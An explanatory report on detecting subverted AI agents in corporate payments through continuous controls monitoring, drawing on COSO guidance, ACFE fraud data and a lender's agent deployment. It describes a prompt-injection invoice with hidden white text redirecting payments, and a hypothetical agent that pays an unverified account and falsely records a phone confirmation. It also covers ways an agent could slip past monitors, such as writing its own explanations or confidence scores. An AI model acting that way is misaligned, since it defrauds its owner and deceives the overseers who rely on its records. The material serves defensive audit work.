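# Detecting a subverted AI agent with continuous controls monitoring

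## What auditors monitor, and what a subverted agent is

Continuous controls monitoring automatically and frequently tests a company's transactions and access rights against control rules. Under the older routine, an auditor checked only a sample of transactions, often months after they took place. Internal auditors, who work inside a company and give its board an independent opinion on its safeguards, developed continuous testing to catch errors and fraud by people.

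Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools, such as posting an entry in the accounts or starting a payment. An outsider may manipulate an agent, or the agent may misbehave on its own, and either way its paperwork can look ordinary. It is an open question whether checks designed for clerks would detect either problem.

### One invoice, from order to ledger

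A factory needs 40 pumps. Its purchasing department issues a purchase order, which commits the company to buy them from a particular supplier at $1,205 each. When the pumps arrive, a warehouse clerk counts them and records a goods receipt. A few days later the supplier sends an invoice for $48,200 to accounts payable, the department that pays the company's bills.

Accounts payable first runs a three-way match, paying the invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the goods receipt. If the supplier billed for 44 pumps or charged $1,250 apiece, the match would fail and someone would have to find out why.

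Once the match succeeds, the department posts a journal entry, a record in the general ledger (the company's central set of accounts) of which accounts change and by how much. This entry raises inventory and the company's debt to its suppliers by $48,200 each. When the payment goes out, a second entry lowers that debt and cash by the same amount. Both entries balance, but that doesn't show they are true, because every journal entry must balance, including a false one.

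The payment software usually takes a supplier's bank account number from the supplier master file, not from the invoice. This file lists the company's approved suppliers with their addresses, payment terms and bank details. Anyone who can edit it can redirect all later payments to a supplier without changing any invoices. The last record of the purchase is a line on the bank statement showing $48,200 leaving the company's account. The bank produces the statement, so nobody at the factory can alter the original.

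### Anomaly tests, reconciliations and segregation of duties

Auditors call safeguards of this sort controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the standards for them in federal agencies, and its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, revised in 2025, distinguish controls by their timing. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens, as the three-way match does. A detective control finds the event afterwards so that someone can correct it, as a search through last week's payments for duplicates does. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally more cost-effective. It also notes that a detective control is only as good as the speed of the correction that follows. Speed matters for payments because money that left a month ago may be hard to recover.

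An anomaly test is a rule or statistical model that flags unusual transactions for review. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, gives several simple examples. One flags every company-card purchase above the holder's authorization limit. Another flags ledger accounts whose balance differs by more than 25 percent from the year before, and a third flags people outside the purchasing department who charge more than $10,000 a month to a card. More elaborate tests replace the fixed limit with a model of what is normal. All of these tests work only if bad transactions differ from good ones in something the company records.

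A reconciliation compares two records of the same events, ideally kept by different parties, and explains every difference. The standard example compares the ledger's cash account with the bank statement. If the statement shows a withdrawal with no matching ledger entry, the ledger is incomplete. A ledger entry with no matching withdrawal may describe a payment that never happened. The three-way match applies the same idea before payment.

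Segregation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one party can both carry out a transaction and approve or conceal it. GAO calls for different people to authorize a transaction, record it, review it and handle the assets. At the factory, the employee who edits the supplier master file should not also release payments. Software can monitor this by reading the access rights in the accounting system and reporting anyone who holds a forbidden combination. Restricting access rights cannot rule out collusion between two or more employees, a limit GAO acknowledges.

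### Where continuous monitoring came from

The idea dates from the late 1980s, when large companies were moving their records from paper into databases and auditors could no longer trace transactions through paper files. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018), a reprint of a 1989 paper, proposed embedded audit modules, which are pieces of code inside an application that capture information of interest to an auditor as the application runs. In the factory's payment software, such a module might copy every change of a supplier's bank details into a file for the auditor. Groomer and Murthy demonstrated the approach on a relational database and added an interface that let the auditor view what the modules had stored.

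AT&T Bell Laboratories was working on the same problem outside the program. Vasarhelyi and Halper built its Continuous Process Audit System (CPAS) for AT&T's internal auditors, who had to examine large paperless systems. A Bell Labs paper, *Continuous Process Audit System*, described CPAS in October 1989, as did a better-known 1991 article, later republished in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018).

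Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, later described how CPAS worked. Placing software probes inside a large operational system risked slowing it down, so the team began with a less intrusive method. CPAS collected copies of the billing system's existing reports, sent them over a network to a separate workstation and extracted the figures into a database. Some of the figures were direct measurements, which Vasarhelyi called metrics, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious data errors and the total dollars billed. Rules called analytics stated how the metrics should relate to one another. For instance, dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed the system's error checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held over. When a figure strayed too far from its standard, an alarm appeared on the auditor's screen.

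The same reasoning extended to a whole chain of processing. In Vasarhelyi's example of long-distance telephone billing, the quantity to control changes at each step, from tapes received to call-minutes, dollars and finally printed bills. The auditor specifies the expected ratio between each quantity and the next, and how far it may vary. Tests that auditors would normally run once a year could then run every day, with the auditor stepping in only when an exception arose. Vasarhelyi acknowledged that somebody has to decide how large a deviation should trigger an alarm, and that most organizations probably lacked the data and experience to set those thresholds.

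For some years this remained largely the business of researchers and a few big companies. Then, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess, in each annual report, whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Section 409 requires companies to disclose material changes in their finances "on a rapid and current basis". Neither section requires continuous monitoring, but a company that has to assess its controls every year has an obvious reason to automate the testing, and software vendors used that reason to promote their products. Adoption was slower than their marketing suggested. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that the practice was still not mainstream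 years after Section 404 took effect in 2004.

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018, a reprint of a 2006 paper) describes a pilot in Siemens' US internal audit department. The researchers put an independent monitoring system on top of Siemens' business software, with read-only access to the company's settings. They concluded that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgment can become formal rules. They also found it critical to prevent floods of alarms, so they ranked alarms in a hierarchy and sent each to the person whose role it concerned. Nearly two decades after the original paper, the IIA still warns that sensitive settings may flag a large number of transactions, though it expects the workload to fall as companies refine their tests.

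Most companies do not monitor their controls continuously in the literal sense, and most do not need to. The IIA suggests that tests for duplicate invoices could run daily, payroll tests every pay period, and card tests once a month, when the statements arrive. Its guide uses "continuous auditing" for what internal auditors do and "continuous monitoring" for what management does, so that auditors do not become responsible for the controls they are supposed to judge. The techniques overlap heavily, and whether a test detects a bad payment does not depend on which department runs it. The guide's chapters on method treat AI as a tool that auditors can use to scan transactions or read contracts. When an AI agent does the bookkeeping, the agent is also part of what auditors have to check.

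### Manipulated, misbehaving or mistaken

A subverted agent works against its owner's interest, either because an outsider manipulated it or because it misbehaves unprompted. Suppose an agent handles the pump invoice and the $48,200 ends up in a bank account that does not belong to the supplier. That could happen in at least three ways, and the agent is subverted in only two of them.

An outsider may have influenced the agent through what it reads. An accounts-payable agent has to read material from strangers, such as invoices and supplier emails. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in a document for the agent to follow. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details with a different account number. A clerk would not see the instruction, but a language model may receive it along with the visible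 text and treat it as legitimate. An outsider can also simply send a convincing email saying that the supplier has changed banks. This is an old fraud against human clerks, and an agent that falls for it is also under an outsider's influence.

The agent may also misbehave with no outsider involved. For example, an agent told to leave no invoices overdue at the end of the month may find that the bank has rejected a payment to a supplier's usual account. It then finds another account number in an old email, pays into that account, and falsely records that it confirmed the number by telephone. It has met its target in a way that its owner would have forbidden.

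The agent may also be mistaken. For example, two suppliers have nearly identical names, and it selects the wrong one in the master file. The company has lost track of the same $48,200, but the agent is not subverted, because nobody steered it and it was neither pursuing a forbidden shortcut nor hiding one.

An agent's mistakes are hard to distinguish from unprompted misbehavior, because the difference depends on what the agent was trying to do, which is hard to establish for a language model. Auditors have traditionally drawn the line at intent. The IIA defines fraud as an intentional act, marked by deceit, concealment or the like, by which individuals or organizations secure an unjust or illegal advantage. Prompt injection fits this definition well enough if the outsider who injects the prompt counts as the fraudster and the agent as the instrument. An agent that falsifies a record unprompted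 fits it badly, because the agent is neither an individual nor an organization in the sense intended and has no obvious advantage to gain. GAO's standards cover improper payments separately, with controls such as matching data before payment and reviewing payments afterwards. That category suits agents better, since a payment to the wrong account is improper whatever the reason for it.

The three cases look the same in the transaction record. In each, the ledger shows a $48,200 debt settled and cash reduced by the same amount, and the bank statement shows the money leaving. A journal entry records the date, the amount, the accounts and the user who posted it. Any reason for the payment appears in a description field, which the agent itself fills in. A check on transactions may therefore find the harm without identifying which case it is. To identify the case, the company needs other evidence,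 such as a log of what the agent read and did.

The company needs to work out the cause because the remedies differ. If the agent mixed up two suppliers, correcting the master file may be enough. After a prompt injection, the company has to find every other document from the same source. If the agent falsified a confirmation unprompted, all its earlier confirmations are also suspect.

### Scoring a check on 100,000 payments

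At a larger company, the same agent might handle 100,000 payments a month. It would read the invoices and the suppliers' emails, run the three-way match, post the journal entries and start the payments. Suppose that in one month 20 of those payments, including the $48,200 for the pumps, go to accounts that do not belong to the suppliers. These numbers are invented to illustrate how rare the bad payments are, at one in 5,000.

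The other 99,980 payments are legitimate, but some of them still look odd. They may go to a supplier the company has never used before, or to one that really did change banks last week. They may also be urgent, unusually large or late. A check for odd payments will flag some of these, and each legitimate payment it flags is a false positive.

Recall is the share of bad transactions that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged transactions that are bad. If a check flags 300 payments in the month and 12 of them are among the 20 diverted ones, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 4 percent, with 288 false positives. Either measure is misleading on its own. For example, a check that flags all 100,000 payments has perfect recall but is worthless, because it doesn't narrow down which payments the staff should review.

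A person has to open each flagged payment, look up the supplier and perhaps make a phone call. The review budget is the number of flagged items that people have time to examine. If staff can examine only 150 of the 300, what the company finds depends on which 150 they open, and the pump payment may be among the rest.

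## The case that ordinary internal controls carry over to agents

Many auditors expect ordinary internal controls to work on AI agents. They regard an agent as another user of the accounting system, with a login, access rights and a trail of transactions, and companies have controlled such users for decades. On this view, a company should extend its existing checks to the agent, adjusting them where necessary, rather than invent a new kind of oversight.

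The fullest statement of this case comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five professional associations, including the IIA. COSO's 2013 framework divides internal control into five components and 17 principles. Deloitte, in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, calls it the most commonly used framework for evaluating controls over financial reporting, an evaluation that Section 404 requires every year. On February 23, 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), by Scott Emett of Arizona State University and four co-authors. Lamb (2026) reported in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, an article in the IIA's magazine, that it applies the existing framework to AI and proposes no new governance structure. Emett and his co-authors did not repeat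 the established advice on older safeguards, such as segregation of duties in accounting software, but wrote that these remain necessary.

### One more privileged user

A privileged user, such as the administrator of a payroll database, has access rights that would allow unusual damage. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) advises companies to treat agents as "privileged system actors". Each agent should have only the access its task requires, a rule known as least privilege. Its actions should be traceable, and a person should be able to intervene or shut it down.

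At the pump factory, an agent that matches invoices needs to read purchase orders and goods receipts, but not to edit the supplier master file. If its account lacks the right to edit that file, the accounting system rejects any attempt to do so, whether the agent is following a hidden instruction in an invoice, misbehaving unprompted, or making a mistake.

BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to auditing computer systems, also keeps the four traditional categories of general control (user access, program changes, computer operations and program development), though they may now have to cover models, data pipelines and agents. BDO tells auditors to check whether a company's periodic reviews of access rights include its agents. A review could easily miss an agent that is built into the accounting software, works through the same screens as a clerk, or connects only through a programming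 interface. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partner agencies recommend managing agents within existing cybersecurity frameworks and denying them broad or unrestricted access. The accounting firm RSM goes further in the IIA's *CAE Bulletin* (2026), advising internal audit departments to treat their own agents as digital team members, with governance, training and accountability similar to those for people.

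COSO had already issued guidance on earlier bots that carry out fixed sequences of steps in office programs. Emett and colleagues point out that these bots follow static rules, whereas generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. That difference may strengthen the comparison with employees, because companies built their controls knowing that a clerk might handle invoices inconsistently or be deceived.

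The comparison depends on how a company sets up its agents. KPMG warns that shared service accounts, which several programs use under one login, weaken the audit trail. It also warns that an automated workflow may merge roles that the company had kept separate, and that agents running on the same model share its flaws.

### What COSO asks for

Emett and colleagues sort the uses of generative AI by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to be a useful guide. They distinguish eight capability types:

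- extracting data from documents
- transforming and combining data
- processing transactions and reconciling records
- orchestrating workflows and carrying out tasks autonomously
- producing forecasts and judgments
- monitoring activity for anomalies
- retrieving and summarizing information
- working with people through a chat interface

An accounts-payable agent combines several of these types. It extracts figures from an invoice, matches them with the order and decides what to do next. The guidance lists risks, controls and measurements separately for each type, so the company would have to combine the lists.

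For transaction processing and reconciliation, the central control is a confidence threshold for posting without human review. In COSO's example, a reconciliation agent posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated level and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence, and an accuracy check on a sample of later postings. The company should also separate the people who configure the agent from those who review its output, keep a full audit trail of unattended postings, and periodically redo some reconciliations by hand.

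The list for autonomous task execution mainly covers who receives each piece of work. An agent that routes invoices for approval might send one to the person who placed the order, which would defeat segregation of duties. COSO therefore asks companies to simulate changes to the routing rules before using them, require several approvals for each change, and display the reason for each routing decision. Afterwards, auditors should check where the work went and look for trends in how often people overrode the agent.

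COSO also distinguishes two ways of using an agent's work as evidence that a control operates. If an agent matches journal entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the postings from the agent's output alone, the company is relying on the AI. It must then document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, justify any sampling, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works. If the manager instead redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items, the company is not relying on the AI and may need less documentation. This is closer to a traditional reconciliation, since someone other than the agent consults the original records.

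Emett and colleagues expect companies to track accuracy, precision, recall and the number of exceptions continuously, and to investigate patterns among the exceptions. Deloitte adds the volume and size of transactions and the percentage that people override. Because routine monitoring may miss a gradual decline in accuracy, COSO also recommends separate evaluations, including tests on historical and hypothetical data and simulated attacks. At the factory, a simulated attack could use a fake invoice with a hidden instruction to test whether the agent follows it and whether anyone notices.

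Many of these measures work better against a mistaken agent than a subverted one. Reversals, for example, rise when people find and correct wrong entries, but nobody reverses a diverted payment that they believe is correct. The posting threshold has a similar weakness if the agent supplies its own confidence score, because a subverted agent could report high confidence in a false match. COSO tells companies to assess whether their fraud controls can detect schemes such as manipulation through crafted prompts, and to expand them where they cannot.

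### Why transaction tests might work on an agent

Continuous monitoring can test every transaction, and an agent's speed makes this more valuable. In the example where 20 of 100,000 monthly payments are diverted, an auditor who examined 60 payments at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the 20. A program that compares the account number on every payment with the supplier's confirmed account would examine all 20 and flag each one that went to a different account, provided the list of confirmed accounts was correct. Full coverage removes the risk of choosing the wrong sample, but a test can still miss a problem in a payment it examines.

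Hidden instructions and persuasive explanations also have no effect on a fixed rule. The program that compares two account numbers does not interpret white text on an invoice's white background or the agent's explanation of the payment in the description field. An AI reviewer that read the same invoice might follow the hidden instruction. Emett and colleagues advise companies to consider whether ordinary rule-based automation would be more reliable for a task, and they suggest comparing an AI system's output with a rule-based benchmark.

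This protection fails if the agent can influence the rule's inputs or how people respond to its outputs. If the agent can edit the list of confirmed accounts, it can make a false payment pass. If the rule flags the payment, the person who decides what to do about it may read an explanation that the agent wrote. COSO says items in the review queue should arrive with enough context for a human decision, but a company that lets the agent write all of that context gives it a chance to persuade the reviewer that its actions were legitimate.

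Transaction tests are also practical because they need no access to the model's workings. Most companies buy their models from vendors, and COSO acknowledges that this limits what they can see of the training data and updates. Even with access, they might not be able to explain what they saw. In a survey for the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE)'s *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, only 6 percent of respondents felt completely confident explaining how AI or machine-learning models make anti-fraud decisions. An auditor can compare a payment with a bank statement without such an explanation.

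Emett and colleagues give an illustrative case of an ordinary check catching an AI's error. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the monthly expense. The team found the omission at the end of the month through variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones, and didn't have to inspect the model. The error was not deliberate, however, and the agent had done nothing to make the figures look right.

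### How 2,402 human frauds came to light

The best evidence on how these checks perform in practice comes from fraud by people, because no comparable body of cases exists for agents. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in which certified fraud examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. Each case had to involve a person defrauding the organization they worked for, the investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure of having identified the perpetrator. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

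ACFE asked how each fraud was first detected. The table lists the answers most relevant here, with notification by law enforcement for comparison.

| First detected by | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months | $163,000 |
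| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months | $138,000 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months | $500,000 |

Automated monitoring was the first to detect only about 3 percent of frauds, and no more than 4 percent in any region. Reconciliation did slightly better, but together the two accounted for only 8 percent of first detections, less than a fifth of the share that came from tips. More than half of the tips came from employees, and fewer employees are there to report fraud when software does the clerk's job.

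The frauds that these two methods found had run for a shorter time. Automated monitoring found its cases after a median of seven months, five months sooner than tips or internal audit. Yet the median loss in those cases was the same as in cases found by tips, and the median for reconciliation was higher. This may be because automated tests tend to detect frauds that take money quickly. The loss figures are also less certain than the shares, because ACFE's table of losses by detection method covers fewer than half of the 2,402 cases. It includes only 50 that automated monitoring found, so a handful of different cases could move that median considerably.

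### Lower losses where companies monitor their data

A different comparison in the same study is much more favorable to monitoring. ACFE asked which controls each victim had in place when the fraud occurred, whether or not those controls found it. About 49 percent of victims had proactive data monitoring or analysis. Their median loss was $70,000, which was 53 percent lower than the $150,000 median for victims without it. The frauds against them also ended sooner, after a median of nine months instead of 16. Among the 18 controls ACFE studied, only management review was associated with a larger reduction in losses.

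Monitoring could produce this difference even if it is rarely the first to detect fraud. Employees who know that software tests every payment may steal less, and auditors may use the data to follow up tips more quickly. But the comparison cannot show that monitoring caused the difference, because companies that monitor their data differ from others in many other ways.

The other controls in the study show how serious this problem is. All 18 were associated with lower median losses. Victims with a code of conduct lost a median of $100,000, compared with $200,000 for those without one, a difference almost as large as the one for data monitoring. Publishing a code of conduct is unlikely to halve a company's fraud losses by itself. Companies that have one probably also tend to have hotlines, active auditors and managers who read the accounts. ACFE compares the controls one at a time, so the difference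 it reports for each may include the effects of the others.

Company size alone cannot account for a gap of $80,000, because the median loss varied only between $100,000 and $126,000 across ACFE's four size groups. This holds even though only 17 percent of victims with fewer than 100 employees had data monitoring, compared with 58 percent of larger ones. Industry may matter more for duration. The 439 banking and financial services cases lasted a median of eight months, four fewer than the cases overall. If banks also monitor their data more than other companies do, some of the faster detection credited to monitoring is due to industry.

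Automated monitoring's low share of first detections needs the same caution, but low adoption is not enough to explain it. Nearly half of the victims had some form of data monitoring, and even if all of the automated detections were at those organizations, the method would have been first in only about 6 percent of their cases. ACFE's technology survey also found that 82 percent of organizations applied at least one kind of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half used anomaly detection or automated red flags.

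Poor use of the method is a better explanation than lack of use. A company may run one test for duplicate invoices and truthfully report that it monitors its data. ACFE found that 36 percent of the victims that changed their controls after the fraud introduced data monitoring and another 30 percent modified their existing monitoring, so many evidently thought their monitoring could be better. Some successes may also be counted in other categories, since an internal auditor who finds a fraud with a data test could reasonably record it as a detection by internal audit.

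The way ACFE collected the cases biases the results both against and in favor of monitoring. A fraud that software stops in its first week is unlikely to become the largest case an examiner handles in nearly two years, so the study probably misses many of monitoring's quickest successes. It also omits every fraud that nobody has discovered, including those that passed all the company's automated tests.

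### From clerks to agents

The 3 percent is not a measure of recall, because nobody knows how many frauds went undiscovered. It also excludes frauds that monitoring flagged after someone else had reported them, so a well-designed test might have much higher recall than 3 percent. The study's data can't be used to calculate precision either, because they don't include the number of legitimate transactions that companies investigated.

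The study also does not include subverted agents, because it covers only fraud by people. This matters most when interpreting its finding that companies with data monitoring had lower losses. Any part of that benefit that comes from deterring employees may not extend to an agent that has never weighed the risk of dismissal. Finding account numbers that do not match should still reduce losses, because the comparison is the same whether a person or an agent started the payment.

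The stronger support for COSO's position comes from the reasons controls failed. ACFE's examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33 percent of cases and a lack of management review in another 18 percent, so a missing safeguard was the main problem in about half of the cases. An override of existing controls accounted for another 19 percent. A company that gave an agent payment rights without the usual safeguards would be repeating a common mistake that COSO's checklists would help it avoid.

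The figures on seniority fit the argument for least privilege. Frauds by ordinary employees had a median loss of $50,000 and lasted eight months, compared with $475,000 and 23 months for frauds by owners and executives. Executives differ from clerks in more than access rights, but the pattern is what one would expect if greater authority made fraud easier to commit and hide. This is a reason to give an agent a clerk's permissions even when it is technically able to do a manager's job.

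The record of human fraud is least reassuring on detection speed. Automated monitoring caught fraud relatively quickly in ACFE's cases, but the median was still seven months. If the agent in the earlier example diverted 20 payments a month, it would have diverted 140 by then. An agent can also change its pace far more easily than a clerk, and could send all 140 in an afternoon. A company that relies on transaction tests would need to run many of them before the money leaves.

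## The case that controls built for people break down with agents

Other auditors, along with consultants and engineers, argue that companies can't simply extend their existing controls to agents, because those controls depend on unstated facts about human workers. A clerk has one login, works at a human pace, does the job much the same way each month, and sits near colleagues who may notice something odd.

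*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, a PwC article by Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), summarizes the old assumptions: "Humans performed actions, systems enforced rules, and auditors reviewed logs." *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (Uniqus Consultech, 2026) adds that traditional controls are designed for software that gives consistent results and changes only through planned releases. PwC, KPMG and Uniqus all sell the kind of redesign they recommend. Engineers who deployed agents at a consumer lender reached similar conclusions, and *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes what went wrong there and what they changed.

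Uniqus still considers COSO's framework sound. It disagrees with COSO only about how much each control depended on people doing the job.

### Shared accounts hide which agent acted

If six agents post through one shared service account, the ledger shows the same user for all six. An auditor who finds the false pump payment can tell which account made it, but not which agent. Sharing an account also weakens anomaly tests that compare a user's activity with its own past, because a change in one agent's behavior may be hidden in the combined activity of all six.

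In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43 percent of organizations had agents using shared or generic service accounts, and 31 percent let agents act under a human user's identity (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). Only 36 percent gave agents dedicated identities, and many organizations used more than one method.

The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for agents, and one headline figure makes the problem sound worse than the responses suggest. Baron's summary states that 68 percent of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity, but that figure includes everyone who did not answer "very clearly". Of the respondents, 69 percent agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator, though only 25 percent agreed strongly.

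The usual reply is to give each agent its own identity. Where one identity has to serve several functions, Uniqus wants the log to link each action to a workflow, a version and an approver. Many companies already use separate identities, but that doesn't show that separate identities expose misuse. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the standards agency NIST, was still asking how companies might identify agents. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center is still collecting comments and has not decided whether to run a demonstration.

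Even a perfect identity system would only show which agent paid the $48,200. If a hidden instruction manipulated that agent, its login is still genuine and the payment may be within its permissions.

### Each system records one part of the transaction

Acciarri and Sullivan describe an unnamed technology company, apparently as an illustration, whose agents work on four vendors' platforms. One agent closes sales in Salesforce, another posts the revenue in Oracle, a third buys outside services through SAP, and a fourth updates sales commissions in Workday. Every agent passes its access review, and nothing triggers an alarm for nine months. Then an internal audit finds 87 cases in which commissions exceeded the company's margin on the deal. No platform had a record of the full sequence because each had recorded only its own step.

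No agent in this example is subverted, and an ordinary margin analysis exposed the loss once it was run on the right data. The example therefore supports joining records more than it supports abandoning transaction tests. The pump factory's three-way match already joins some records, but the factory may still lack a link from those documents to the agent's steps, such as the email it read before it paid.

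PwC recommends shared identifiers and central logging to connect the whole chain. Acciarri and Sullivan give no results for this remedy, but Guda and colleagues tried a version of it in production.

### What worked in a customer-onboarding system

The lender used agents for Know Your Customer checks, which verify an applicant's identity before the lender opens an account. An orchestrating agent ran a fixed sequence of sub-agents that verified identity documents, retrieved credit-bureau data and determined whether the applicant needed extra verification. The earlier process, a mix of automated rules and human review, handled about 100 cases a day and usually took two to three days per case. The agents finished about four in five cases the same day. The rest went to people, who finished them within a week.

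At first the agents ran under service accounts with far more rights than any single task required, and access reviews found rights that no role could justify. The tools kept logs but did not connect them to individual cases, so an auditor starting from a rejected application could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind the decision.

The engineers then required every tool call to carry the case number, which let internal auditors reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case from that number alone. Of all the replies in this debate, this one has the best evidence from production. The change took a lot of work, because the team had to modify and retest every existing tool.

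Three other measures helped in production:

- **Structured records.** The orchestrating agent assembled the sub-agents' results into a recommendation with reasons, which satisfied the documentation requirements in later internal reviews.
- **Policy versions.** The system recorded which approved version of a policy each decision relied on.
- **Redaction.** Software extracted only the necessary fields from applicants' documents and removed personal data before the model received anything. Cases that needed other information went to staff.

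At the factory, a similar extraction step might discard white text hidden on an invoice, but it would still pass on a fraudulent account number in the correct field. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that redaction reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not eliminate it.

The deployment's most serious failure came from a delayed policy change, not an attack. The compliance team had removed an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying the old policy because the new one was still awaiting human approval. The system's monitoring missed the problem, and internal auditors discovered it. The paper is inconsistent about the approval step, describing it as both the source of the delay and part of the remedy.

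### What the lender had to prove

Guda and colleagues found that research on attacks had not prepared them for the evidence regulation requires. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. If a prompt injection silently changes the decision, those reasons may be false, and the lender can breach the rule even if it loses no money.

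Their paper also covers rules beyond this deployment. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that assess creditworthiness, these duties apply from December 2, 2027. FINRA tells the US brokerage firms it oversees to consider guardrails on agents' actions, and holds them responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. By contrast, US bank regulators expressly excluded agentic AI from the model risk guidance they revised in April 2026.

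A log that explains a decision will not necessarily flag a bad one. Guda and colleagues prove that their automated check approves a case record exactly when it meets five conditions:

- every step carries the case number
- the agent uses only permitted tools
- the policy is current
- the model receives only redacted data
- an auditor can reconstruct the basis for the decision

The proof assumes, among other things, that no tool call bypasses the logging and that the access rights are correct. Even then, a complete record may document a wrong decision. The engineers also propose checking the recorded reasons against those the policy implies. This would expose an injection that caused a decision to violate policy, but not one whose result complied with policy. An agent that misused a right it legitimately held could also meet the five conditions.

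The production results came from audits and routine operation rather than a trial with subverted agents, so they include no recall figure. Outsiders cannot check the results because the lender's records are confidential and the public version of the software runs only on synthetic data.

### Agents work faster than reviewers

KPMG warns that because agents work so fast, an error in one task can spread to other parts of the financial reporting process. An agent may also rely on another agent's flawed output because its task doesn't include checking that output. Uniqus says that fraud schemes such as changing a supplier's bank details are old, but that agents add speed, volume and "the absence of a person in the middle who might notice".

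This is a strong objection to monthly reviews but a weaker one to continuous monitoring. At the company with 100,000 payments a month, a monthly test could run after all the payments had gone out. A daily test would limit the number sent before a check to about 5,000, assuming 20 working days in the month. Uniqus also recommends a hold whenever a supplier's bank details change, so that someone can verify them independently before the next payment run.

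Even when tests run faster, people still have to resolve the exceptions. In the onboarding system, the automated path could handle more cases without additional reviewers, but about one case in five still needed a person. At that rate, 100,000 payments a month would produce 20,000 referrals. Routine invoices are probably easier to settle than credit applications, so the number could be much lower. Uniqus recommends its hold as a control but does not report how much loss it prevents.

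### A model update can make the baseline obsolete

Many anomaly tests need a baseline, a record of normal behavior to compare new transactions with. Last year's entries may be a good enough baseline for a clerk, but an agent's behavior can change overnight when its vendor updates the model. The new version might word its descriptions differently, or send different invoices to human review. A test based on the old version's behavior could flag harmless work or miss a real problem.

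Choosing a fixed model version may not prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in May and June 2026. The effect it measured averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers confirmed that their procedure and the version name had not changed, and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. They inferred this from one case, and a fault in the experiment could also have produced the eight zeros.

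A company can at least watch for such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tests a method that sends a model a very short prompt and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. On a benchmark of small changes to models, the method was more accurate than the best earlier methods and cost orders of magnitude less. It can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change affects how an agent handles invoices.

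In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that when an agent's model version changes, financial institutions suspend the agent, replace its baseline, and reinstate it only after it passes new tests. For the highest-risk agents, the new baseline would need at least 500 samples of the agent's stated reasoning, and people would have to review at least 10 percent of them. The procedure relies on the version that the provider reports, so an unannounced update might not trigger it.

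Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their monitor only in a simulation of 17 agents, using artificial data and no language model. It flagged all seven agents whose behavior they had altered and none of the other ten. But with a badly calibrated threshold, it flagged about 90 percent of normal agents in the highest-risk group. They did not test the procedure on a real model update.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automated gates that block an update until it meets safety and performance standards. But a new version can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, according to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which examined six model updates on six benchmarks. It found no single signal that reliably predicted which cases would fail. At the factory, an update could improve invoice processing overall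 while causing errors for one group of suppliers.

Rebuilding the baseline can also conceal subversion. If an agent is already diverting payments while the company collects new samples, the test may then treat those payments as normal. Fixed rules avoid this problem. Checking a payment's account number against the supplier's confirmed account and doing a bank reconciliation both work the same way after an update.

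### Fewer colleagues to report a problem

Employee tips first exposed roughly 24 percent of the frauds in ACFE's study. ACFE also found that 84 percent of perpetrators had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, such as unusual closeness to a supplier or refusing to take vacations, during which a substitute might discover the fraud. An agent shows no such signs, and it may have no colleague who sees its daily work.

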